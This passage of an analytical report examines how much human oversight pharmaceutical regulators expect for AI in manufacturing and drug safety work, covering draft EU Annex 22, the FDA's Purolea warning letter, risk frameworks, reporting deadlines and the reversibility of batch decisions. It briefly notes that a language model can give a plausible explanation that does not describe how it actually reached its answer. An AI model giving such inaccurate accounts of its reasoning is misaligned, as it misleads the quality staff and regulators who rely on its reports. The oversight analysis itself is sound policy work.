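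EMA expected the workshop to produce a report but does not appear to have published one. According to *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), the inspectors planned to give the European Commission a final text of Annex 22 in the fourth quarter of 2026. Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, and no final version appears to have followed. The July 2025 exclusions remain the published position, though they may not last.

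### Banning models or limiting uses

A ban by model type is easy to inspect. An inspector can ask whether the model keeps learning in use, then run the same file through it twice and compare the results. Neither check depends on the firm's opinion of the risk. Under a rule based on use and risk, the firm that wants the tool also writes the assessment that justifies it, and the inspector has limited time on site to find a weakness. IFPMA considers the draft too restrictive, but also warns that time constraints can lead to misunderstandings when inspectors examine complex AI.

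There are also technical reasons to treat language models differently. Drapeau argues that several of the draft's controls are difficult to apply to them. The draft requires test data that was not used in training, but a firm that buys a language model usually cannot find out whether its test cases, or near copies, were in the training data. The draft also calls for an explanation of which input features led to a result, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't describe how it reached the answer. Finally, a supplier that hosts the model may change it without the firm noticing, which leaves the firm with test results for a model it no longer uses.

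Industry's main objection is that risk comes in degrees. In its response to the consultation, ISPE (2025) argued that dividing applications into critical and non-critical oversimplifies risk, and that firms should be able to use advanced models in critical applications after rigorous evaluation. It wanted the annex to build on ICH's three classes or on a graduated scheme like the FDA's. It also warned that allowing only static models in critical applications would restrict innovation, but this argument is weaker because it applies to almost any safety rule.

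Banning a type of model can also exclude models that lack the problem the ban was meant to prevent. A firm could run a language model on its own computers, freeze it, and set it always to choose the most probable next word. With suitable software, the model would be static and give the same output for the same input. The draft excludes generative AI and language models by name, so it would still bar this model from critical applications. Drapeau's concerns about training data and explanations would still apply, but the concern about unannounced changes would not.

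The ban covers only critical applications, which limits its advantage for inspectors. An inspector can establish the type of model in minutes but then has to decide whether the application has a "direct impact", a phrase the draft does not define. ISPE also criticised the missing definition and said companies might interpret the scope too cautiously. A company eager to use a language model could just as easily interpret it too leniently.

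EMA's question about decisions that no safeguard could cover suggests that regulators could ban AI from certain decisions instead of banning certain models. They could ban it from the final release of a sterile batch, for example, and require stronger evidence for probabilistic models everywhere else. An inspector could check a short list of decisions about as easily as a list of model types, and the list of decisions wouldn't become outdated whenever the technology changed. Agreeing on the list would be difficult, but regulators already have to settle which applications are critical.

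### A summary for the person who closes a deviation

Whether a language model's summary has a "direct impact" on product quality depends on how that term is defined. Suppose a quality specialist has to close the deviation on the dryer, and a language model gives her a half-page summary of the 12-page file. The summary leaves out the file's record that the same dryer overran twice in the previous month, so she closes the deviation as an isolated event. Nobody checks the dryer's timer, and the dryer keeps overdrying granules.

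The firm could use the draft's wording to argue that the impact is indirect, because the model changed nothing in the factory, and a qualified person made the decision and could have opened the full file. An inspector could use the same wording to reply that a specialist who reads only the summary relies on the model to select her evidence. If the firm also keeps the summary in the official record, an invented detail would damage the integrity of its data even if every tablet were sound.

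The laboratory still tests how fast tablets from later batches dissolve, and that test would probably detect the effect of overdrying. The summary therefore affects the product indirectly.

But the same software, doing the same task as in the dryer case, might summarise a deviation in which a glove tore on a line that fills sterile vials, and leave out that the operator carried on for 20 minutes. The main test that follows is a sterility test on a small sample. If one vial in 1,000 is contaminated, a sample of 20 has only about a 2 per cent chance of including a contaminated one. The specialist's reading of the file is the last control likely to stop the batch, so the omission has a direct and possibly severe effect on product quality.

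A firm therefore can't classify the summariser permanently. It could limit the tool to deviations where a later test would reveal the fault, but someone would first have to sort the deviations correctly. It could also have the specialist read the whole file before she sees the summary, but then the summary would save her little time. The draft's rule for non-critical applications has the same problem, because staff can't tell whether a summary omits something important without knowing what is in the original.

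Drapeau suggests defining the task more narrowly. A model that is good at retrieving and summarising related deviations for a human investigator may be bad at determining the probable root cause, so the distinction is useful for deciding what to test. The summary can still do harm, since an investigator who never sees the two earlier overruns is unlikely to suspect the timer.

### Inspecting filled vials

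Visual inspection affects product quality more directly than most summaries do. After a line fills and seals vials of an injectable medicine, people or machines check them for particles, cracks and other visible defects. Some jurisdictions require this for every filled unit. If a cracked vial passes, bacteria may enter through the crack, and later checks on samples are unlikely to include that vial.

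The draft would allow a static, deterministic image model to do this work. IFPMA claims that such models can reject fewer good vials than older software, but it gives no rates. A model can reject fewer good vials by rejecting fewer vials overall, which would also let more defective ones through. A firm therefore needs to know both the detection rate (the share of defective vials that the inspection catches) and the false-reject rate (the share of good vials that it throws away).

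Under the draft's "no decrease" clause, the acceptance criteria for a model must be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces, so the firm has to know how well its current process works. Drapeau says, without citing a survey, that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people they want to replace. Visual inspection is one of the easier processes to measure. The firm can mix vials with known defects among good ones, have its inspectors examine the set several times without knowing which are which, and then run the same vials through the camera system.

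Suppose such tests produce the detection rates below, and a batch of 100,000 vials contains 1,000 defective ones. All the figures are invented.

| Defect | Vials with the defect | People catch | The model catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratched glass | 900 | 720 (80%) | 855 (95%) |
| Visible particle | 80 | 56 (70%) | 60 (75%) |
| Hairline crack | 20 | 18 (90%) | 12 (60%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 794 (79%) | 927 (93%) |

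The model is much better than the inspectors overall, but it misses eight cracked vials and they miss only two. Unlike most scratches, a crack can cause an infection. The no-decrease clause does not specify whether a model has to match the old process for each type of defect or only overall. Elsewhere, PIC/S would let firms divide test data by the type and severity of defect and set different criteria for each group. Because severity varies so much here, the firm should apply the clause to cracks separately, and this model would then fail to meet it.

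Testing the model also requires enough cracked vials. If a model caught 27 out of 30, its detection rate would be 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 73 to 98 per cent. If it caught 270 out of 300, the interval would narrow to about 86 to 93 per cent, which still would not prove that the model was at least as good as inspectors who catch 90 per cent. The draft requires enough data for adequate statistical confidence in every subgroup. This is hardest to achieve for rare defects, including some of the most dangerous.

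False rejects complicate the comparison. If inspectors wrongly reject 1 per cent of the 99,000 good vials in the batch, the firm loses 990. If a model wrongly rejects 3 per cent, the firm loses 2,970, even if the model catches more defects. The firm can usually adjust the model to reject fewer vials, but it will then miss more defective ones. The clause contains no rule for weighing false rejects against missed defects. For most products, a high detection rate is best for patients, but when a medicine is in short supply, the lost vials can also mean untreated patients.

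The firm must also decide what counts as the process the model replaces. Suppose older inspection software catches 95 of every 100 defective vials, and people then re-examine everything it rejected and mistakenly return five of those 95 to the batch. The whole process then catches 90 per cent of defective vials. If a new model replaces both steps, 90 per cent is the minimum it must catch, and a firm that compared it only with the old software would set a stricter standard than the draft requires.

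In its comments, ISPE accepted that a model should perform at least as well as what it replaces where the two can be compared directly, but noted that AI may change the process too much for such a comparison. Another weakness is that the minimum depends on the factory, so the clause prevents a factory from getting worse but doesn't establish that the result is good enough. A model that catches 80 per cent of particles would pass where inspectors catch 70 per cent and fail where they catch 85, although patients might receive the same medicine from both sites.

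If the model passes, the firm still has to choose a level of oversight. Human approval of all 100,000 vials would mean repeating the inspection by hand. Exception handling, in which the model decides the clear cases and an inspector examines those it marks as undecided, is more practical. This is little human involvement for an output with a direct and possibly severe effect, but the firm can justify it because it has measured the model's errors on vials whose condition it knew. Important omissions in a deviation summary are much harder to count. A specialist may therefore need to be more involved in reviewing the summary than an inspector is in checking the vials, even where the summary affects the product less directly.

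## Regulatory consequences

A factory that has measured its inspection model's errors can justify leaving most vials to the model. For some other decisions, good test results are not enough, because regulators also care who decides and how. The law may reserve the decision for a named person or unit. The decision may also produce evidence that a regulator will rely on, or require a report by a deadline. These consequences aren't always in proportion to the decision's effect on the product. For example, correcting a typing error in a production procedure doesn't change the tablets, but the quality unit still has to approve the new version.

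### Decisions reserved for people

In the United States, the main provision is section 211.22 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 211.22). eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives the quality unit authority over materials and batches, and responsibility for "approving or rejecting all procedures or specifications" that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The unit must also approve or reject products that another company makes for the firm under contract. Since a firm keeps that responsibility when it contracts out manufacturing, it probably cannot pass it to a software supplier.

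The section reserves only the approval for the unit, so a language model could draft a specification, compare it with earlier ones and recommend approval. The section doesn't contain the word "human", and the regulations define the unit as a person or an "organisational element", so a firm might argue that software could belong to the unit. The FDA rejected that idea in 2026, when it told a manufacturer that a human representative of the unit had to clear an AI agent's work.

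EU law requires a Qualified Person to certify each batch, and Annex 16 explains how to meet this requirement. According to the European Commission, the Qualified Person must personally ensure that the manufacturer's licence permits the certification, that the firm has met any extra national duties, and that the certification is entered in a register. None of these duties concerns the condition of the tablets, and the Qualified Person may delegate those that do, such as confirming that test results meet the specification and that investigations are complete enough.

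The annex allows delegation to "appropriately trained personnel or third parties" and does not mention software. A firm could probably still use AI for these tasks as part of its quality system, since the annex recognises that the Qualified Person has to rely on that system. But she must know the steps she takes responsibility for in detail, and should be aware of any deviation that could affect compliance. She may consider certifying a batch with an unexpected deviation if the product meets its registered specifications, staff have investigated thoroughly and corrected the cause, and a risk assessment finds the impact negligible. If an AI summary left out the dryer overrun, she could not judge whether the batch met these conditions.

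Certification also limits the choice of oversight level. Until the Qualified Person certifies a batch, it should stay at the manufacturing site or travel under quarantine, and the firm should have safeguards to keep it out of saleable stock. A veto window that released the batch unless she objected within four hours would break this rule, because her silence is not a certification. So would exception handling in which she saw only the unusual batches. The firm can choose only between having her judge each batch from the file herself and having her approve an AI's recommendation.

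### The Purolea warning letter

The FDA applied section 211.22 to AI in a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), is dated 2 April and followed a three-day inspection in October 2025. BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers* describes it as apparently the first FDA warning letter to explicitly address AI in drug manufacturing.

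The factory had many problems besides AI. The FDA's investigator saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas. The firm had released products without testing them for microbes, and had relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The firm also marketed two products as treatments for shingles and genital herpes, and the FDA classed both as unapproved new drugs.

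The firm told investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. It had used AI to create product specifications, procedures, and master production or control records. These records are the templates for making and checking every batch, so an error in one can recur in each batch. Nobody at the firm had adequately reviewed the documents for accuracy or compliance with GMP, and the FDA cited this as a violation of section 211.22(c), which covers approving procedures and specifications.

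Investigators also found that the firm had distributed drugs without validating its manufacturing process. The firm said it had not known about this requirement because the AI agent never told it. A careful review of the AI's documents might not have revealed the gap, because there was no validation document to review and the reviewer would have had to know already that the law requires one. In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), Kalie Richardson, a lawyer at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, said that nobody at the firm seemed to know enough about GMP to recognise when the AI was wrong.

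Purolea had already stopped making drugs. The FDA asked it to list the discontinued products, explain how it would verify those still on the market, and commit to notifying the agency before it resumed production. The FDA also advised it to have a qualified consultant audit the whole operation. If the firm resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, "any output or recommendations from an AI agent must be reviewed and cleared" by an authorised human representative of its quality unit.

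### How much review "any output" requires

Read literally, that sentence requires human approval of everything an AI agent produces for GMP work. An agent could not mark a routine suitability test as passed or assign an investigation until someone in the quality unit approved. The requirement would also rule out veto windows, exception handling, and letting the agent handle individual cases without a person.

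There are good reasons to doubt that the FDA meant to go so far. A warning letter concerns one firm's violations and does not amend the regulations. The sentence cites procedures and specifications as examples, and section 211.22 already requires the quality control unit to approve those. The letter also uses "AI agent" loosely, for a tool that wrote documents and gave advice but did not act through other software. The FDA's draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), includes a hypothetical model that checks the fill level of every vial in a batch. The firm separately measures a sample of vials, but the example does not have anyone approve the model's result for each one.

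Richardson thinks the FDA objected to inaccurate documents that nobody had reviewed, not to the use of AI to draft them. James Boiani of the law firm Epstein Becker Green likewise told BioSpace that he considered the case "a traditional action where AI is heavily involved". Vernessa Pollard of DLA Piper said that the FDA expects firms to validate AI for each GMP use, and that a human must also be in the loop.

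In *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (National Law Review, 2026), Epstein Becker Green discusses how much review the FDA expects. Under a reasonableness standard, a company might review less as it proved that a tool was more reliable, which could encourage innovation. The law firm presents this as a possibility rather than the law. It warns that quality staff have little incentive to review less while the question remains open, because the FDA could hold them responsible for violations.

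The commentary also quotes a later statement by Michael Davis, acting director of the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, reported by Inside Health Policy. Davis called AI a legitimate aid, but said that an expert human representative of the quality unit must clear and authorise any output or recommendation from an AI agent "before it can be acted upon". He said the FDA would treat over-reliance on AI as a GMP violation. His statement weakens the narrower reading, because he was describing a rule for manufacturers in general. The rule would also prevent manufacturers from letting an agent act first and giving a person time to reverse the result.

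In 2023, the industry group ISPE told the FDA that human involvement should be proportional to a model's use and risk (Al-Faruque, 2023, *Stakeholders seek risk-based approach from FDA on regulating AI/ML for drug development*). ISPE thought that models offering suggestions needed less human involvement than models making decisions, and that independent decisions such as batch release needed the most. However, the wording that Davis and the warning letter share requires clearance for suggestions too.

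The lawyers' argument is compatible with that wording for documents. The FDA wants a person to clear each output, while the lawyers ask how thorough that review has to be. A specialist might check AI-drafted specifications line by line at first and then, after 200 accurate drafts, concentrate on the numerical limits and anything new, while still approving every draft. Having a person clear every output doesn't work for 100,000 vial images, because at one second each, a reviewer would need almost 28 hours per batch.

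A cautious firm would have its quality unit approve anything an agent writes or recommends for GMP work. For the vial model, it could rely on thorough validation, the unit's prior approval of the model and its limits, and the unit's final approval of the batch. The FDA has not explained whether prior approval of a model would count as clearing its outputs. If prior approval does not count, the literal reading would prohibit the kind of automated inspection the agency used as an example in its draft.

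### Evidence that regulators rely on

Some AI outputs become evidence for a regulator. A drug company might include a model's shelf-life prediction in its application to sell a drug. If the predicted shelf life is too long, the regulator may approve it, and every later batch will carry an expiry date that is too late.

The FDA's January 2025 draft covers AI that produces information or data to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Those decisions include the FDA's own and the actions companies take under FDA rules, including GMP. The draft excludes AI used in drug discovery. It also excludes AI used for internal efficiency, such as help with writing a submission, if that use doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

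The draft describes how a company establishes a model's "credibility", meaning justified trust in its performance for a particular job. The company defines the question it wants to answer, then the context of use, which covers what the model will do and what other evidence will help answer the question. It assesses the model's risk and plans tests to suit that risk. After running the tests and documenting the results, including any departures from the plan, it decides whether the model is adequate for the job.

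Model risk combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how significant the harm from a wrong answer would be, given its severity and probability. The company rates the consequence without considering how it will use the model, so adding a second test can lower only the influence rating. The draft combines the ratings in a matrix rather than a formula and allows for expert judgement.

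One of its examples is a clinical trial of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to predict which participants are at low risk and can go home. The model's prediction will be the only basis for that decision, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly classed as low risk could have the reaction without proper treatment, so the consequence of an error is also high. Together, these two factors make the model high risk.

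In the vial example, the consequence of a wrong fill volume is also high, because it could lead to medication errors. But the company measures the volume in a representative sample of each batch before release. The FDA therefore rates the model's influence as low and its overall risk as medium.

The low rating deserves some scepticism because small samples often miss scattered faults. If 1 per cent of the vials are underfilled, a sample of 20 has only about an 18 per cent chance of including one. The sample would probably reveal a pump that underfilled the whole batch, but the model would provide most of the evidence about scattered faults. A company should check whether the second test would catch the errors the model is likely to make before it treats the model's influence as low.

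A human reviewer's approval should lower the model's influence only if she examines other evidence, such as the raw data. The draft includes the level of oversight among the activities that should match the model's risk, but it doesn't specify how much human involvement is needed at low, medium or high risk.

The FDA document still appears to be a draft. The agency's website marked it "Not for implementation" in March 2026, and the US health department's database still listed it as a draft in late July. On 16 November 2026, the FDA (2026) said that a key priority was a regulatory framework for "super intelligence", its new term for AI under an executive order. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that several of the agency's AI leaders have left, including its chief AI officer. Tala Fakhouri, whom the FDA had named as a contact for the draft, told Bilodeau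 that it was unclear who now led the agency-wide work on AI.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) uses "high patient risk" for AI whose errors affect patient safety, and "high regulatory impact" for AI that substantially affects regulatory decisions. An earlier version used "high risk", but the EMA changed the wording after the EU AI Act gave that phrase its own legal meaning, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

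A use of AI can have a high patient risk, a high regulatory impact, or both. A model that sets doses in a small early trial poses a high patient risk, even if the results have little influence on the final approval. A model that analyses the main outcome of a late trial has a high regulatory impact, even if no participant's treatment depends on it. AI that helps determine the approved dose for individual patients has both.

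For uses in either category, the EMA expects companies to reassess the system after any significant change to its supporting software or hardware. In a clinical trial, regulators may ask for the full model architecture, development logs and training data. If a model may strongly affect a regulatory decision, the EMA always recommends discussing it with regulators, sometimes while the company is still planning.

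The paper's short passage on manufacturing refers companies to existing risk-management guidelines until regulators revise the GMP rules. But the paper accepts that some models will operate without a human in the loop. For these models especially, the company should have a plan that covers likely failures, the consequences of wrong predictions, and how to suspend the model. This is more permissive than Davis's position, although the EMA was discussing models across the whole life of a medicine and he was discussing AI agents in GMP work.

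The EMA and FDA do agree on some general principles. Their joint *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) lists ten, each a sentence or two long. It calls for proportionate oversight and for performance assessments of the complete system, including how people and the AI interact. A company that relies on reviewers to correct a model would therefore need to test the reviewers and the model together.

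### Reports with a deadline

Drug companies must collect and report suspected side effects after a medicine goes on sale (pharmacovigilance). US regulations (21 CFR 314.80) give a company 15 calendar days to report an adverse event that is both serious and unexpected. An event is serious if, for example, the patient died or was hospitalised, and unexpected if the product's current labelling does not list it. EU law allows 15 days for serious suspected reactions and 90 days for non-serious ones that occur in the EU.

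The 15-day US period starts when the company first receives the information, whether or not anyone has read it. If an AI puts a serious report in a low-priority queue and a person opens it on day 20, the company has already missed the deadline. A veto window also uses up part of the 15 days.

The deadline is even shorter in manufacturing. 21 CFR 314.81 gives a company with an approved US drug application three working days to notify the FDA of information that a distributed batch has failed a specification. In the earlier example, the tablets with the low laboratory result were still in quarantine. If they had already reached pharmacies, a delay in assigning the investigation could also have delayed a report to the FDA.

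AI can help with most of the steps in handling an adverse-event report.

| Step | What AI can do | What a mistake can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Finding reports | Look for possible side effects in emails and call transcripts | The company does not learn that a case exists |
| Matching duplicates | Identify two reports about the same patient | Staff merge two separate cases into one |
| Entering and coding data | Fill in the form and translate "my skin went yellow" into a standard medical term | The case is missing when someone searches for liver problems |
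| Judging seriousness | Recommend "serious" or "non-serious" | The company misses the deadline |
| Assessing the cause | Retrieve similar cases and summarise the patient's history | The company underestimates a link with the drug |
| Submitting the report | Send the completed form to the regulator | The regulator receives it late or with errors |

Matching duplicates and filling in forms are the easiest steps to automate, because staff can check the output against the original report. Judging seriousness is harder. A patient might write that she felt exhausted, her skin went yellow and "they kept me in overnight". The overnight stay may well count as hospitalisation, even though she didn't use the word "serious" or "hospital". A model that gave most weight to the exhaustion could classify the case as non-serious.

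The company would then probably miss the deadline, and might not ask her doctor for the liver test results while they were easy to obtain. Other patients could also suffer. If the drug causes only four recognisable cases of liver injury in a year, losing one may mean it takes longer for someone to notice a pattern, while doctors go on prescribing the drug without a warning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company receives 10,000 reports a year, of which 1,000 are serious. A model sends possible serious cases to staff and closes the rest without human review. At one setting, it misses 20 serious cases and sends staff 900 non-serious ones. At a more cautious setting, it misses five serious cases and sends staff 2,700 non-serious ones. To catch the 15 additional serious cases, staff must read 1,815 more reports a year, which takes about 300 hours at ten minutes each. That extra work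 seems reasonable for a new drug whose side effects are still poorly known.

Kandikatla and Radeljić's low-risk example, the automated processing of non-serious reports, depends on this earlier sorting. If the same AI decides which reports are non-serious and confidently mislabels a serious one, no person will review it. To reduce this risk, the company could use fixed rules to send every report mentioning a death, an overnight stay or a pregnancy to a person, whatever the model recommends. It could also let the model label cases "serious" without approval, since mistakes there mostly waste staff time, and require human approval only for "non-serious" labels on newer drugs.

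Regulators leave companies considerable freedom in using AI to process adverse-event reports. The FDA draft lists this as a possible use of AI. It notes that companies usually keep their pharmacovigilance procedures on file for inspectors instead of submitting them, and that they remain responsible for surveillance and reporting whatever technology they use. The EMA would even allow companies to classify reports and score their severity with models that keep learning, although draft Annex 22 excludes such models from critical manufacturing uses. The company must still validate the model and monitor its performance. If staff accept the model's labels without much thought and the model then learns from them, it may learn to repeat its own mistakes.

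More specific rules are coming. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which brings together regulators, companies and academics, lists human oversight and a risk-based approach among the guiding principles in its 2025 report on AI in pharmacovigilance. The EMA is preparing its own guidance as a set of questions and answers. In early results from a survey on what it should cover, regulators and companies ranked human oversight as the most critical topic, according to the EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting on data policy. The EMA expects to consult on a draft in spring 2027.

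### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the developer, must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

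Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that suits a high-risk system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so an organisation could comply by having someone review only flagged cases, or by giving someone time to veto a decision before it takes effect. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

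Article 14 was due to apply to the first high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. At the EMA meeting in June, European Commission staff agreed to work out what the final amendments would mean for medicines.

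The EU AI Act may require very little of most drug factories. Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that most uses of AI in the life of a medicine will fall outside the Act's high-risk requirements. The product-safety laws that the Act refers to include those on medical devices, but not those on medicines. Its list of sensitive uses covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, but not drug manufacturing.

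The high-risk list includes AI that assigns tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour or personal traits. A tool that assigns out-of-specification investigations based on how fast each analyst closed earlier cases might therefore be high-risk, while one that only checks who is on shift probably would not be. The image model that decides whether to reject a cracked vial would normally not be high-risk, even though a vial it wrongly passes could reach a patient.

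## Reversibility

The third factor is reversibility, which can differ between two mistakes made by the same model. When an inspection model rejects a good vial, the vial is still in the factory, where an inspector can look at it again the next day. A cracked vial that the model passes may reach a hospital before anyone learns of the mistake.

### Four questions

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) suggests treating reversibility as a continuum, based on what it would cost to restore the earlier state. He points out that in one sense nothing is reversible, because time runs one way, so someone who plays tennis instead of working has lost that afternoon for good. To place an AI decision on the continuum, a firm has to determine whether it can undo the action, what that would cost, whether someone will notice the error in time, and whether the action has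 already triggered others.

The third question is easy to overlook because it concerns the people around the action rather than the action itself. In BioPharm International's *GxP Inspection-Ready AI Tools* (2026), the quality executive James Meckstroth lists the detectability of errors and the reversibility of the outcome as separate risk factors. A firm needs to consider them together because it won't reverse an error it hasn't noticed.

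| Action | Can the firm undo it? | What does undoing it cost? | Will someone notice an error in time? | What might it trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a batch | Yes, by changing its status | Usually a review and some days of storage | Probably, because someone is waiting for the batch | Late deliveries, or a shortage |
| Releasing a batch | Only partly, through a recall | A lot, and more as the packs spread | Perhaps not, if the tablets look normal | Sales, prescriptions and doses taken |
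| Destroying a batch | No | A new batch, and the weeks it takes to make | Probably not, because the evidence has gone too | A replacement order, or a shortage |
| Changing a setting in continuous manufacturing | The setting, but not the tablets already made | The tablets made in the meantime | Only if sensors or tests pick up the effect | Further processing of the faulty material |
| Overwriting a record | Only if a copy of the old value exists | Minutes with a copy | Probably not, if the new value looks plausible | Later decisions that rely on the new value |

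In continuous manufacturing, ingredients enter one end of a line of connected machines and tablets leave the other end without a break between steps. Suppose an AI sets the feed rate of the active ingredient too high on a line that makes 100,000 tablets an hour. An operator can restore the old rate in seconds. But if nobody notices for 20 minutes, the line will have made about 33,000 tablets that are too strong. If the line can divert them to waste, the firm loses only those tablets. If they have dropped into a drum with 300,000 good ones, the firm may lose the whole drum.

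Destroying a batch of tablets ensures that nobody takes them, but staff can't retest them afterwards, apart from any samples the laboratory kept. If an AI condemned a sound batch because of a faulty reading, the firm may never find out, and the AI may repeat the mistake.

A firm can make some actions more reversible. If its laboratory software keeps the old value alongside each new one and records who made the change and when, staff can trace and correct a wrong entry. If the software overwrites the old value, they may have nothing to restore. The same AI tool might therefore need human approval to edit records in a laboratory that overwrites old values, but only regular checks in one that keeps them.

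### Holding and releasing a batch

The two possible outcomes of one decision can need different levels of oversight. Suppose an AI checks the file on the overdried tablets and can either hold or release the batch. If it wrongly holds the batch, a reviewer can release it the next morning and the firm loses a day, but if it wrongly releases the batch, the firm has to recall tablets from wholesalers, pharmacies and perhaps patients.

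The firm could let the AI hold any batch at once, with a person reviewing the hold within a day, but require human approval for every release. The law already requires a person to decide on each release, but the firm has more choice about holds. A single oversight level for both decisions would work badly, because if holds also needed approval, a suspect batch could leave the warehouse while the request waited in someone's queue.

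Freeing a held batch is also a release, so it needs the same approval as any other release. Each wrong hold is easy to undo, but many of them can make a wrong release more likely, so this approval matters most when an AI holds too many batches. If 28 of the 30 batches it holds each month are sound, reviewers may come to expect false alarms and free the two bad ones without much thought.

### What a recall can undo

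US rules distinguish between taking back a batch before and after it goes on sale. According to eCFR's *Title 21*, removing or correcting a product is a "stock recovery" if the product is still on premises under the firm's control and the firm has released no part of the lot for sale or use. Removing or correcting a marketed product is a recall if the FDA considers the product illegal and would take legal action over it.

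Suppose the overdried tablets are an anticoagulant, and the firm discovers three weeks after release that they dissolve too slowly. It has to work out where they went and how dangerous they are. According to the list reproduced by CustomsMobile, the information a recalling firm gives the FDA includes the amount produced, an estimate of how much is still in distribution, the number of direct customers and a proposed recall strategy. The firm is also responsible for promptly notifying those customers, according to eCFR's *Recall communications*.

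The recall strategy sets whether the recall stops at wholesalers or extends to pharmacies or patients. The firm then has to confirm that everyone at that depth knows about the recall, which it can do by phone, visit or letter, according to RAPS. Public warnings are for urgent cases in which other ways of preventing use of the product seem inadequate, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule.

How fast a product is recalled depends largely on the firm. FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021) lists the products that the agency can order firms to recall or stop distributing, which include biological products and controlled substances but not drugs in general. For an ordinary tablet, the FDA would normally have to request a recall, unless a court-approved settlement with the firm gave it the power to order one. Before making a request, the agency generally gathers enough evidence to support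 a seizure, injunction or warning letter. Its lawyers then review the draft request, and an associate commissioner signs it.

A firm has to consider whether it can reverse the harm as well as the action, because even a perfect recall retrieves only the tablets that patients have not yet taken. The firm might retrieve every unsold pack of the anticoagulant within a day, but a patient who had already had a stroke might never recover. The FDA classifies recalls by the harm that the product could do. Class I means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. Class II covers harm that is temporary or "medically reversible", and cases where serious harm is only a remote possibility. Class III means that harm is unlikely.

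### The expected loss under a veto window

Under a veto window, the expected loss per decision is

p[dc + (1 − d)L]

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that someone notices the error in time, c is the cost of undoing it, and L is the loss if it stands. When the AI is wrong, the firm loses c if someone notices and L if nobody does.

Suppose, using invented figures, that p is 1 per cent, c is 1,000 and L is 100,000. If people notice 90 per cent of errors in time, the average loss per error is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100,000 = 10,900. At one error per 100 decisions, the expected loss is 109 per decision. If people notice only 30 per cent of errors in time, it rises to 703, even though the AI makes no more errors and its actions are just as easy to undo. In the earlier example of a four-hour window that opened and closed while the manager was at home, d was zero, so with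 these figures the expected loss would be 1,000 per decision, the same as with no window.

Human approval stops some errors before they take effect, but reviewers have to check every case and still miss some errors. If each review costs 50 and reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors, approval costs 50 + 0.01 × 0.2 × 100,000 = 250 per decision. The window costs less than this when people notice 90 per cent of errors and more when they notice 30 per cent. The two cost the same when d is about 76 per cent. If reviewers caught only 30 per cent of errors, approval would cost 750, more than a window with the same detection rate.

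This comparison favours the veto window because the formula leaves out the cost of watching. Someone who notices 90 per cent of errors is probably reading most of the cases. If that also costs 50 per case, the window costs 159, compared with 150 for approval with the same detection rate. The difference of 9 is the average cost of undoing the errors that people notice. It may well be worth paying to avoid making every case wait for an approver.

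The result changes when an action is expensive to undo, because better monitoring after a release then cannot replace a careful decision before it. If c is 80,000, as it might be for a recall, raising d from 30 to 90 per cent reduces the window's loss only from 940 to 820, excluding the cost of monitoring. Approval with 90 per cent detection still costs 150.

People may notice more errors during a veto window than when approving an action in advance, because they can see the action's effects. An analyst who receives an investigation she isn't trained for will probably complain, whereas an approver might not have known about the gap in her training. But nobody has to look at a notice during a veto window, whereas an action that needs approval can't happen until the approver responds.

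The average also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. When people notice only 30 per cent of errors, almost all of the 703 comes from seven decisions in every 1,000 that each cost 100,000. The firm can put a price on those seven if they are lost batches, but a price is harder to defend if they are strokes. Sunstein describes a second meaning of irreversibility, the loss of something that is qualitatively different from what money can replace, though not infinitely valuable. For such losses, the firm should probably first set a limit on how often the error may occur, then use the formula only to choose between arrangements that meet that limit.

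### Waiting for more information

The formula treats the chance of error as fixed, but a firm can often learn more before it acts. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made an economic case for caution in such cases. Their example, which Sunstein recounts, is a redwood forest that the authorities could preserve or open to clear-cut logging. If they allow logging now, they effectively lose the forest for good. If they wait, they may learn more about its value, and they can still allow logging later. A calculation based only on today's best estimates leaves out the value of being able to act on what they learn later, which economists call quasi-option value.

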